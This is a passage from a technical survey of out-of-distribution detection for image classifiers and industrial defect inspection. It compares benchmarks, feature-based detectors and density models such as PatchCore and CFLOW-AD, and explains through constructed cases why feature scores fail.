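Benchmarks for object detection, in which a model must locate objects as well as name them, have the same problem. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found people and dining tables in OOD sets for models trained to detect both. They also found that a model made no predictions on up to 59% of the images in one set. AUROC and FPR@95 exclude those images, so they don't penalize a model for overlooking unknown objects.

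### How little newer detectors gain on new classes

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate new classes from changes in style. They selected 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21k, which was collected the same way as ImageNet. They removed any class that contains an ImageNet class or belongs to one, and picked the final classes by hand. They then averaged AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks and compared the results with those on OpenImage-O, which comes from another source.

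| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 |
| kNN | 0.760 | 0.593 |

ASH improves on maximum softmax probability by 0.055 on OpenImage-O but does 0.003 worse on ImageNet-OOD. None of the eight newer detectors in the experiment improves on maximum softmax probability by as much as 0.01 on ImageNet-OOD. Mahalanobis distance and kNN do much worse, but the experiment includes no transformers, on which Gaussian scores tend to do much better.

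Several further tests suggest that the gains on older benchmarks came partly from image style. Yang and colleagues enlarged a photograph of an ostrich, an ImageNet class. The classifier still named it correctly with 98% confidence. ViM scored the original photograph as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the enlarged one as more normal than only 61.6% of them. The researchers also ran the detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so no class should count as unfamiliar to it. The detectors still flagged blurred images as OOD and treated noisy ones as ID, but performed near chance on ImageNet-OOD images.

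The largest logit's small gain of 0.007 comes from giving more normal scores to ID images that the classifier gets wrong, which raises the AUROC because those images are still ID. It does not come from catching more OOD images, since the largest logit and maximum softmax probability rank ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. A detector used to catch mistakes should instead give misclassified images more abnormal scores. When the task is to accept only correct predictions, maximum softmax probability scores 0.869 and the largest logit 0.841.

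ImageNet-OOD is also biased, because it leaves out every class of living thing to avoid ambiguous labels. More than half of NINCO's classes, by contrast, come from a collection of species photographs. A detector's rank on one of these datasets may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on the other.

### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. They used eight OOD sets, grouped as near, far, extreme and synthetic. No detector was best for every training recipe.

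More accurate classifiers were again not always better at OOD detection. Averaged over the 21 detectors, AUROC rises with classification accuracy from networks trained to resist adversarial attacks up to those trained with the standard recipe, then falls slightly for recipes that raise accuracy further through strong regularization, such as MixUp and CutMix. Müller and Hein saw a similar effect in two ViTs with the same pretraining, where the more accurate one was much worse at detecting OOD images.

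### Groups of tied winners

A single average ranking of detectors means little if their order changes with the data, the network and the training recipe. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) instead looks for groups of detectors that are statistically tied for first place under particular conditions. It uses four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20, and Tiny ImageNet. The networks are VGG-13, an older convolutional design, trained from scratch in three ways, and a fine-tuned ViT. Of the 22 scores, half use the classifier's outputs and half use its features. They include Mahalanobis distance with and without unit-length features, but not relative Mahalanobis distance or the plain kNN score.

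They sort the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by distance in CLIP's feature space. Two of their four measures compare whole distributions of images, one measures the angle to the nearest class centre, and one compares images with the names of the ID classes. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups. Images of house numbers are mid for the CIFAR datasets and far for Tiny ImageNet. Unlike OpenOOD's grouping on ImageNet, this method doesn't depend on how well the detectors perform, although similarity in CLIP's feature space may differ from similarity in that of the network under test.

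Their main measure, AUGRC, is based on accepting inputs in order of confidence, most confident first. It is the share of all inputs wrongly accepted so far, averaged over all stages, so lower is better. For OOD detection, they exclude ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so a score cannot gain by favouring misclassified images, as the largest logit did on ImageNet-OOD.

The scores are then ranked within each combination of dataset, training method and measure. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ, and a Conover test checks each pair of scores. Every pair in the top group must be tied, meaning that the two scores do not differ significantly. For example, if A has the best average rank, A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A and C differ significantly, the top group is A and B. The tests do not correct for the number of pairs. With a correction, every top group keeps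 its members and some gain more, so inclusion in a top group is firmer evidence than exclusion.

The winners change with the size of the shift:

| Network | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy, largest logit | CTM, fDBD, energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| ViT | No clear family | Kernel PCA error | Residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM compares the direction of a feature vector with the class averages, fDBD measures its distance to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide adjusts the energy score by similarity to the nearest neighbours. Kernel PCA error measures how badly a feature vector fits a low-dimensional, curved description of the ID features. pNML is computed on the output side. On convolutional networks, scores based on the gaps between logits do best for small shifts, while scores based on feature geometry become more competitive as the shift grows. On the ViT, scores that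 measure what a low-dimensional description of the features leaves out do best for larger shifts. Most of these top-performing scores are simple in the sense that they need no additional network.

Mahalanobis distance rarely reaches a top group here. Scaling features to unit length improves it in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT, but not by enough to put it in a top group. On ImageNet, however, the unit-length version scores best most often, in 34% of comparisons, against 6% for the original. Dropping the directions of smallest variance also improves the original score on convolutional networks in 50 of 64 comparisons, but does not bring it into a top group.

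The choice of OOD sets weakens some of these results. The sets include a resized version of LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from OpenOOD because visible artifacts make its images too easy to detect. How the shifts are grouped also affects the outcome. With CIFAR-100 and the ViT, combining mid and far shifts produces an eight-way tie, while separating them gives one winner for mid shifts and two for far shifts.

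### Predicting which detector will work

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also try to choose detectors for a new network without any OOD images. They use the network's training data to compute eight measures of neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to shrink to a point. These include how evenly the class means are spread and how closely they line up with the classifier's weights. For each of the 22 scores, they fit a logistic regression on the VGG-13 networks to predict the probability that the score is in the top group. They shortlist scores with a probability of at least one half.

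They then apply the same regressions to ResNet-18 networks. Regret is the difference in AUGRC between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22, so it is zero when the shortlist includes the best score overall. They compare the shortlist's regret with that of always using CTM, the best fixed choice, and that of random shortlists of the same size.

| Shift | Always CTM | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
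|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The predictor cuts regret by 55%, 75% and 80% compared with the best fixed choice. But each shortlist contains about eight scores, and regret counts only the best of them, which nobody could identify without OOD images. Picking eight scores at random achieves more than half of the improvement. Compared with random shortlists, the predictor cuts regret by 36% for near and mid shifts and 65% for far ones. The measurements seem to carry useful information, but less than the comparison with the best fixed choice suggests.

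The method also works only between closely related convolutional networks. For 47 ImageNet models and for fine-tuned ViTs, its predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones, and for self-supervised networks they failed on far shifts. The method therefore does not yet help much with the extractors that people now use most.

### Classes that the network saw in pretraining

In a benchmark, a class counts as unseen if it is missing from the ID data, even though a pretrained network may have learned it as a labeled class during pretraining. Krumpl and colleagues avoid this problem by using only networks trained on ImageNet, but this also excludes the pretrained extractors whose success needs explaining.

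Bitterwolf and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They checked each of NINCO's 64 classes against those of ImageNet-21k and found that 55 overlap and 9 do not. If pretraining helps mainly because the network has already seen the OOD classes, it should help much more on the 55. Seven of their architectures appear both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. Averaged over these pairs, pretraining lowers FPR@95 by the following number of points:

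| Score | 9 classes absent from ImageNet-21k | 55 classes present in it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| kNN | 17.0 | 14.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 21.2 | 13.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 13.3 |

For the three distance scores, pretraining helps at least as much on the classes that were absent from the pretraining data as on those that overlapped with it. This is good evidence that pretraining improves the features generally, beyond teaching the network the particular OOD classes. However, maximum softmax probability gains more on the overlapping classes. So does Mahalanobis distance on the ViT, the network with the best results, improving by 33.8 points on the overlapping classes and 24.9 on the others.

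Nine classes are a small sample, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the two groups also differ in difficulty. A class can be missing from the list of labels while similar objects appear in the pretraining images under another name. The check is even harder for CLIP and DINOv2 because their pretraining did not use a fixed list of classes. It would require searching the images themselves for fur seals and donuts, which none of these surveys does.

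## Constructed cases in which feature-based detection fails

A benchmark average can show that a detector fails, but rarely why. Researchers have therefore built cases to make feature scores fail, choosing the ID and OOD data so that a single weakness determines the result. Feature scores can fail in three ways. The features may lack the information that separates OOD inputs from ID data. They may contain it, but with so much irrelevant variation that it barely affects the score. Or the OOD inputs may lie where ID data are sparse but a Gaussian assigns high density. A richer density model fitted to the same features can correct only the third failure.

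A classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD features, which served as a ceiling in the scaling experiments, can help tell these cases apart. If it also fails, the features probably lack the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs. If it succeeds where the detectors fail, the features contain that information but the detectors don't use it.

### Features that lack the relevant information

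A network trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. If some feature that separates trucks from cars also fits the dog, the network will confidently classify the dog as a truck. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) build on this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a feature score measures whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input comes from another distribution. If the dog's features match a truck's, no density model of those features can separate the two, however flexible it is.

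Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a very small network, on the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10. Its confidence on dogs was indistinguishable from its confidence on trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance on its features detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a plot of the two main feature directions, the dogs almost completely overlap the cats. Li and colleagues did not train a labelled classifier on these particular features, so cats and dogs may still differ in other directions.

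Even with labelled examples, a linear classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD using features from two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible. That claim is too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate more of the images. The 5% error on the giant DINOv2 is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on how much the features overlap.

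Larger networks and more pretraining data improved detection, but slowly. FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 80.4% for a ResNet-50 to 44.8% for the giant DINOv2 with the largest logit as the score, and from 77.4% to 56.2% with maximum softmax probability. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k did much better than others of similar accuracy, but the ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21k, so these networks had already trained on the classes that were meant to be new.

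Training on some outliers works only if they resemble the outliers that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unknown" class. The network put bottles and cans in the unknown class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Another remedy is to regularize the feature space during training. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that this removed the overlap between ID and OOD densities in its experiment. It uses the term "feature collapse" for cases where OOD inputs are mapped to the same features as ID inputs.

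### How much broad pretraining fixes

The argument about cars and trucks depends on the network having learned only from ID labels. A self-supervised network trained on a huge collection of photographs had to represent both dogs and trucks before anyone chose the ID classes. Barkley and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.970 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with a frozen DINOv3 and one Gaussian. This result would be hard to explain if feature scores were unsuitable in principle. Li and colleagues themselves recommend extensive pretraining, but they think it doesn't remove the basic mismatch.

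The clearest comparison uses ID data from a single domain, such as satellite images or slides of colon tissue. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) held out a third of the classes in each dataset as OOD data from the same domain, and used digits, house numbers, textures, photographs and chest X-rays as OOD data from other domains. The table gives FPR@95 for kNN, averaged over ten datasets.

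| Features | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned on ID labels | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ID labels | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2 as a filter, then the fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

All slides of colon tissue have the same general appearance, so that appearance doesn't help distinguish the classes. A classifier can discard it and then fail to detect that a photo of a house number is out of distribution. Frozen DINOv2 keeps this information even for unusual domains, with an FPR@95 of 0.1% for chest X-rays against colon tissue. Fine-tuning on the ID labels removes much of it. The filter in the last row rejects any image farther from the training data in DINOv2's feature space than 99% of the training images, and passes the rest to the fine-tuned network.

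*Domain Feature Collapse* proves that if training keeps only what the labels require, supervised training on one domain must discard all information about the domain. Real networks keep more than that, and the measurements in *Beyond the Class Subspace* suggest that some domain information usually remains. On six of its eight datasets, the features of a ResNet-50 varied in about as many effective dimensions as there were classes. Yet in 38 of 40 experiments, out-of-distribution images had larger components in the remaining dimensions than in-distribution images did.

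Mahalanobis distance should magnify those components because it divides by their very small ID variance, but in practice the constant that keeps the covariance invertible limits this effect. Training the network to reproduce some of DINOv2's features, in addition to predicting the labels, lowered FPR@95 on other domains by an average of 11.6 points for Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 for kNN.

Frozen features have the opposite weakness. On new classes from the same domain, DINOv2 gets 79.7%, which is worse than either fine-tuned network. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) explains this with a theorem like the one about domains. If a network can solve its training task without the features that determine the labels, and it discards everything the task doesn't require, no detector based on its features can recognize a new label.

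One test used photographs of faces, with some facial expressions held out as OOD data. SimCLR, a self-supervised method that learns to match altered copies of an image, gave an AUROC of 0.520 with kNN and 0.550 with Mahalanobis distance. A diffusion model that fills in hidden parts of the image reached about 0.55, so the richer model did not help. A supervised classifier reached 0.708 using maximum softmax probability as the score.

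These SimCLR networks were trained only on the ID images, so the experiment does not test broad pretraining. A CLIP-based detector does. Its best version beat the supervised classifier on new kinds of food (0.849 against 0.788) and new car models (0.811 against 0.692), but no version exceeded 0.587 on facial expressions. Web captions often name dishes and car models, but a caption with the word "angry" may accompany a picture of a fist. Broad pretraining is therefore an answer to the argument about dogs and trucks, but the network learns only the distinctions that help with its pretraining task.

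### Features with too much irrelevant variation

*No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) argues that making features richer, with the aim of representing everything, eventually makes detection worse. It compares the problem to looking for an unusual stone in a mine. One stone is the largest, another the hardest and a third the softest, so each stone stands out less as the search covers more properties.

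Their model is a general version of the earlier example with a thousand features. The normal data follow a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, and anomalies differ only by a shift of $\Delta$ in one of them. The detector knows the true density and flags inputs whose squared distance from the mean exceeds a threshold. For normal inputs this squared distance averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. The shift raises the average by only $\Delta^2$. If the threshold lies $y$ standard deviations above the normal average, then for large $d$

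$$\text{share of anomalies caught}\approx\text{share of normal inputs flagged}+\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{4\pi d}}\,e^{-y^2/2}.$$

The detector's advantage over random guessing thus shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. With a shift of 3 and a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs, the detector catches 85% of anomalies using only the relevant feature, about 7% using 1,000 features, and about 6% using 10,000. As in the earlier example, a normalizing flow could not improve on this.

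Larger networks need not get worse, because a better network may also increase the shift. To keep the advantage constant, $\Delta^2$ has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so four times as many irrelevant directions require a squared shift twice as large. Both outcomes occurred within the DINOv3 family in experiments by Barkley and colleagues, where larger models made CIFAR-100 images easier to detect but house numbers slightly harder.

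Reiss and colleagues first illustrate the trade-off with medical records that have eight attributes. They fitted kNN to healthy patients and used it to detect diabetes, adding attributes in order of relevance. Performance rose up to the fourth attribute and fell with each one after that. They then turned to images of cars and faces. In each experiment the normal images shared one value of an attribute, such as a happy expression, while everything else varied. Other values of that attribute counted as anomalous. These are the AUROCs on features from DINO:

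| Attribute that differs | kNN | Linear classifier trained with anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Camera elevation | 0.774 | 0.837 |
| Person's identity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facial expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

A linear classifier can identify expressions and beards from the features, so the features contain that information. But they also encode who is in the picture, and differences in identity account for most of the distance between neighbours. The detector works well when the anomaly is a new object or person.

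These experiments support the claim about swamping better than the claim about scale. They do not compare different sizes of the same network, and the more expressive features usually did slightly better, although none of those tested solved the problem. On facial expressions, kNN scored 0.538 with a network trained from scratch on the normal images, 0.572 with a pretrained ResNet-18 and 0.600 with DINO.

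Fine-tuning the network on labels for the relevant attribute did help. In a harder version of the experiment, where the normal images had several expressions, kNN scored 0.547 on an ordinary pretrained ResNet-18, 0.708 after fine-tuning on expression labels, and only 0.553 after fine-tuning on identity labels. Choosing the wrong attribute can make detection much worse. Fine-tuning on head angle lowered the AUROC for new identities from 0.975 to 0.728. A linear classifier could still separate them perfectly, so the features still contained the identity information, but it no longer had much influence on the distances.

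A follow-up, *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023), turns this into the principle that a detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. This is hard to do when the anomaly is unknown. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose the number of feature directions on ImageNet networks, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. On the ViTs, this removed almost all the error that their linear classifier could avoid. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only ID data, produced little or no improvement on these ViTs.

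They also suggest that a detector needs a suitably coarse description of the data. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, spread over 10 cat breeds and 1,000 dog breeds. A model of the breeds would make each dog look a hundred times as unusual as each cat, although neither is an anomaly if the goal is to detect other animals. A more accurate model of the breeds would not correct this mistake.

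Text classifiers can have the same problem. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) removed messages about Mac hardware from a collection of newsgroup posts and fine-tuned a language model on the rest. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's features detected the missing topic with an AUROC of 0.91, while the better of Mahalanobis distance and kNN reached only 0.57. Balachandran points out that a detector fitted to ID data has no information about the mean of the OOD data. It can measure how far an input lies from the ID data but cannot determine which direction separates OOD inputs from ID ones.

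The near-OOD images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* remain difficult even for the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3. Without a labelled classifier, it is unclear whether the features lack the relevant information or contain it in a form that is hard to detect. The results for image-text models give weak evidence of both. For four of the eight models, the best detector was one that also uses individual patches, so the single vector for the whole image may lose local detail. Supplying a large vocabulary of negative labels improved detection for six of the eight by 1.4 to 8.7 points, so the features may also contain relevant information that a detector misses unless labels indicate what to look for.

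### Features trained to ignore corruption

Some networks learn to give a photograph nearly the same features whether it is sharp, blurred or noisy. This helps with classification but makes it harder to detect problems such as a dirty lens. It is probably why Bhuyan's diffusion detector scored much lower on corrupted images with DINOv2 features (0.569) than with ResNet-50 features (0.981).

Bhuyan could predict this difference from ID images alone, by adding blur and noise to them and measuring how far the average log-likelihood fell. It fell by 81 to 93 with DINOv2, 180 to 282 with CLIP and 691 to 4,171 with the ResNet-50. Across all six diffusion models, two for each network, a larger fall always went with a higher AUROC on corrupted images. This match is partly expected because blur and noise are among the corruptions in the test set, but the check is easy to run for anyone who knows which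 corruptions to expect.

The paper calls DINOv2 nearly blind to corruption, yet kNN on the same features reached 0.867. Another of Bhuyan's measurements suggests that corruption changes the features. Under one of the DINOv2 models, class labels explained 24% of the variation in log-likelihood on clean images but only 11% on corrupted images. If corruption left the features unchanged, that share would have stayed the same. DINOv2 seems to weaken the signal of corruption without removing it, and the diffusion model then misses much of what kNN detects.

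### Failures that a richer density can fix

Li and colleagues also test whether better generative models solve the problem. In their simplest example, ID data has mean 0 and OOD data has mean 2, both with variance 1. A Gaussian model with the correct mean of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's mean to −5 makes it fit the ID data badly but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible, because larger inputs now always score as more anomalous. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the same model's AUROC would be 0.079, and the ID data doesn't indicate which way to move the model's mean.

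The same conflict appeared in their experiment on ResNet-50 features, where moving the covariance towards the identity matrix worsened the fit but improved detection. When the covariance is the identity matrix, Mahalanobis distance becomes Euclidean distance from the nearest class mean, and high-variance directions get more weight. Suppose 10 of 1,000 feature directions have variance 100, the rest have variance 1, and OOD inputs shift by three standard deviations along one of the 10. Mahalanobis distance with the true covariance then has an AUROC of about 0.56, and Euclidean distance about 0.85. Euclidean distance would do worse if the shift were along a low-variance direction.

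Their experiments with larger generative models are less informative about features. RealNVP flows that fitted CelebA faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but they worked on pixels. A diffusion transformer trained to generate ImageNet pictures did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It often accurately reconstructed textures from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them. This model works on a compressed form of the image meant for generating pictures, so its failure may be weak evidence about diffusion models that use DINOv2 features.

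A richer density helps when the features contain the relevant information and OOD inputs fall where ID data are sparse, but the simple model has the wrong shape. The empty space between two classes, which a single Gaussian treats as the most normal region, is the standard example. The constructed cases sort by cure as follows:

| Problem | Labelled classifier | What can help | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
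| Information missing | Fails | A broader extractor, or a second one | New facial expressions, on features that encode only identity |
| Information swamped | Succeeds | Labels or other guidance about what matters; fewer irrelevant directions | New facial expressions, on features that encode expression and much else |
| Gaussian has the wrong shape | Succeeds | kNN, a mixture, a flow or a diffusion model | Inputs midway between two classes |

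Most of the published failures belong in the first two rows. kNN failed on the faces in Reiss and colleagues' experiments, and since kNN does not assume a Gaussian shape, the shape of the model is unlikely to be the main problem there. The boundaries between rows are not always sharp, since fine-tuned networks in principle retain traces of domain information, but these are too faint for an ordinary score to use.

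An engineer without OOD data can approximate the labelled test by holding out one ID class at a time. The held-out class must be absent from the training data of both the classifier and the detector. Balachandran found a benchmark of scanned documents that broke this rule by treating memos as OOD although both had been trained on them. One detector's AUROC was 0.326, while a labelled classifier separated the memos perfectly. After retraining without memos, the same detector scored 0.911, and kNN rose from 0.634 to 0.924. Even when done correctly, this test covers only new classes that resemble the known ones, so it would not reveal that a network is insensitive to blur or cannot recognize an image from another domain.

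## Evidence from inspection, medicine, language and robotics

In most image-classification benchmarks, OOD inputs are pictures of new classes, and a wrong decision has no practical consequences. A factory has to find a scratch on an otherwise normal part. A missed scratch means a customer gets a faulty part, and a false alarm wastes a good one. Among applied fields, industrial inspection also has the longest record of comparisons between neighbour distances and normalizing flows.

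### How the detectors map defects

A small scratch hardly changes a feature vector that describes a whole image, so inspection detectors use patch features. A frozen network produces one vector for each cell of a grid laid over the image, and the detector scores every cell. The detector's training images show only good parts, because defects are rare and their forms are hard to predict.

PatchCore, introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), applies the nearest-neighbour idea to patches. It stores patch vectors from the training images in a memory bank $\mathcal M$ and scores a new patch $u$ by its distance to the closest one:

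$$a(u)=\min_{m\in\mathcal M}\lVert u-m\rVert^2 .$$

Storing every patch would take too much memory, so PatchCore shrinks the bank by repeatedly keeping the vector farthest from those already kept. This removes near-duplicates but preserves rare normal patches. The scores, arranged on the grid and enlarged to image size, form the defect map.

AnomalyDINO (2025) does the same with DINOv2 features and needs only a few reference images. According to *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), it uses cosine distance and scores an image by the average of its highest 1% of patch distances. On a 48 × 48 grid, this is the 23 most unusual patches, so a small defect can still determine the score.

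PaDiM fits a separate Gaussian at each grid position and computes a Mahalanobis distance there, which suits parts that always lie in the same place. CFLOW-AD replaces these Gaussians with a normalizing flow that takes a patch vector and its position and returns a log density. FastFlow runs a flow with convolutional layers over the whole grid, so neighbouring patches also affect each patch's density. Both methods treat low density as a sign of a defect. All these detectors can use the same frozen features.

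### Results on MVTec AD

The standard dataset for industrial inspection, MVTec AD, covers 15 kinds of object and texture. PatchCore raised the image-level AUROC from PaDiM's 0.979 to 0.991. At the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, it misclassified 42 of 1,725 test images, or 2.4%. Even this error rate could be expensive in a factory. If it applied to good parts, a line making 10,000 parts a day would wrongly reject about 240.

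The leaderboard site Codesota lists FastFlow at 0.994, PatchCore at 0.991, CFLOW-AD at 0.983 and PaDiM at 0.979. These results come from separate papers that used different feature extractors, so gaps this small don't show which kind of score is better.

The methods differ more when one model has to cover all 15 categories, the setting that *ADer* (2024) was built to test. In *A Comprehensive Library* (2025), PatchCore reaches 0.988 and CFLOW-AD reaches 0.916 after at most 100 epochs. PatchCore's memory bank can store patches from every category, while CFLOW-AD's flow has to learn all their distributions together. Longer training might have helped CFLOW-AD.

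### The same features for all three scores

*ADPretrain* (2025) offers a much better controlled comparison. It tests PaDiM, PatchCore and CFLOW-AD on five inspection datasets, giving all three methods the same frozen features from each of five extractors. It then repeats the tests with features adapted to finding defects.

The adaptation keeps the extractor frozen and works in two steps. The method first matches each image with eight reference images of good parts and computes how its patch features differ from theirs. A small network then transforms these differences. It is trained on normal and defective patches from Real-IAD, another inspection dataset, to make the vectors of normal patches short and those of defective patches long. A second training objective separates the two groups by direction.

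These are the image-level AUROCs, averaged over the five datasets:

| Extractor | PaDiM | PatchCore | CFLOW-AD | PaDiM, adapted | PatchCore, adapted | CFLOW-AD, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | 0.894 | 0.862 | 0.930 | 0.908 | 0.923 | 0.938 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.912 | 0.891 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.914 | 0.952 |
| CLIP, base | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.902 | 0.912 |
| CLIP, large | 0.849 | 0.879 | 0.923 | 0.937 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
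| ImageBind | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| Average | 0.886 | 0.873 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.920 | 0.931 |

On the original features, the flow beats PatchCore in 23 of the 25 comparisons and PaDiM in 22. This is the strongest evidence for flows in any of the experiments on frozen features. On ImageNet, by contrast, diffusion models mostly lost to kNN. The flow's lead over the better simple score grows with the larger extractor, from 0.036 to 0.042 between the two sizes of DINOv2 and from 0.026 to 0.044 between the two sizes of CLIP.

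Adapting the features cut the flow's average lead over PaDiM from 0.040 to 0.003, and PaDiM came out ahead in 14 of the 25 comparisons. The length of the feature vector, used as a score without a density model, rose from a chance-level average of 0.508 to 0.930. But the adaptation used labelled defects, which ordinary detectors are not trained on. The result therefore shows that simple scores are enough once the features separate defects from normal variation, which general pretraining had not achieved here.

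Part of CFLOW-AD's advantage on the original features may come from the set-up, in which all images were only 224 pixels wide and every method ran with default settings. PatchCore's AUROC on VisA, a dataset that includes circuit boards, was 0.828 with the base DINOv2. When Pröll and Hegenbart ran PatchCore on the giant DINOv2 with only four training images per category, it came within 0.004 of the single-subspace method of *SubspaceAD*, so its AUROC was about 0.94. Another possible reason for the advantage is that CFLOW-AD uses each patch's position and PatchCore does not. PaDiM also uses position, and on average it does slightly better than PatchCore on the original features.

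### Other richer models on patch features

Results on Real-IAD are mixed. The usual measure for defect maps is AUPRO, which averages how much of each defective region the map covers at various thresholds, so that large defects don't dominate. *Multi-Flow* (2025) lists AUPROs of 0.915 for PatchCore, 0.905 for CFLOW-AD, 0.818 for PaDiM and 0.879 for its own flow, which combines several views of an object. *MATCH* (2026) fits a flow-matching model, a relative of diffusion models, and reports that it still beats PaDiM when both use features from a small DINOv3. That comparison leaves out PatchCore, the stronger of the two simple baselines for locating defects.

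Pröll and Hegenbart's mixture of local subspaces shows when a more flexible model is worth having. Compared with a single subspace on DINOv2 features, it changed the image-level AUROC on VisA as follows:

| Type of object | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Several instances in one image | +0.020 |
| Circuit boards | +0.028 |
| One instance | −0.007 |

A circuit board contains many kinds of region for the mixture to separate, while a single simple object contains few.

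More components don't always help, even on complex objects. Going from one subspace to two lowered the average AUROC from 0.941 to 0.918, and it recovered only at about 16 components. Each patch is scored by the subspace that reconstructs it best, and with two large subspaces, the one with more directions can reconstruct almost anything, including defects. Assigning patches to components at random still improved image-level AUROC by about 0.007, so some of the gain comes from extra capacity, but locating defects well required clusters of similar patches.

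Even improved patch density scores cannot catch every defect. *Flownomaly* (2026), another few-shot detector, produces an empty anomaly map for a cable whose wires each look normal but are in the wrong order. PatchCore would probably have the same problem because it scores patches one at a time.

### MVTec AD 2

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test because the leading methods on older datasets often differed by less than one percentage point. It has eight scenarios and more than 8,000 images, with transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. None of the methods first tried on it reached an average AUPRO of 60%. MVTec keeps the labels for part of the test data on its own server to prevent people from tuning their methods on them.

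In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) compared methods by pixel-level F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pixels that are defective) and recall (the share of defective pixels that are flagged). The table shows some of their results, first under the training lighting and then under a mixture of familiar and new lighting.

| Method | Approach | Training lighting | Mixed lighting |
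|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Neighbours, convolutional features | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | Small trained networks | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| SuperAD | Neighbours, DINOv2 features | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| RoBiS | Trained reconstruction | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| ISVL | Trained reconstruction | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | Neighbours, DINOv3 features | 57.4% | 54.4% |

Nearest-neighbour methods produced both the worst and the best results in this table. The extractors improved between PatchCore and SuperADD, but so did many other parts of the method. *SuperAD* (2025) builds its memory bank from 16 images per category. SuperADD uses all the training images except those reserved for setting the threshold, varies their brightness to imitate lighting changes, processes large images in overlapping pieces and fills gaps in the resulting maps. Roming and colleagues do not separate the effect of DINOv3 from these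 changes in the comparison.

F1 also depends heavily on the threshold, unlike AUROC. A detector can rank pixels well and still get an F1 near zero if it flags far too many pixels. SuperAD originally chose a threshold for each category from labelled test images, which a factory would not have for a new product. SuperADD instead holds back one eighth of the normal training images, finds the distance that 95% of their patches fall below, and multiplies it by a constant of about 1.3 to 1.5 to set the threshold.

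Results vary widely between products. SuperADD reaches 88.5% on fabric but only 26.4% on wall plugs and 11.6% on cans, and mixed lighting lowers the result on cans to 0.4%. It often fails to detect thin scratches and missing parts. The comparison includes neither CFLOW-AD nor FastFlow, so it does not show whether flows or neighbour distances work better. The strongest competitors to neighbour search here are trained networks that reconstruct normal images.

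### Images from production

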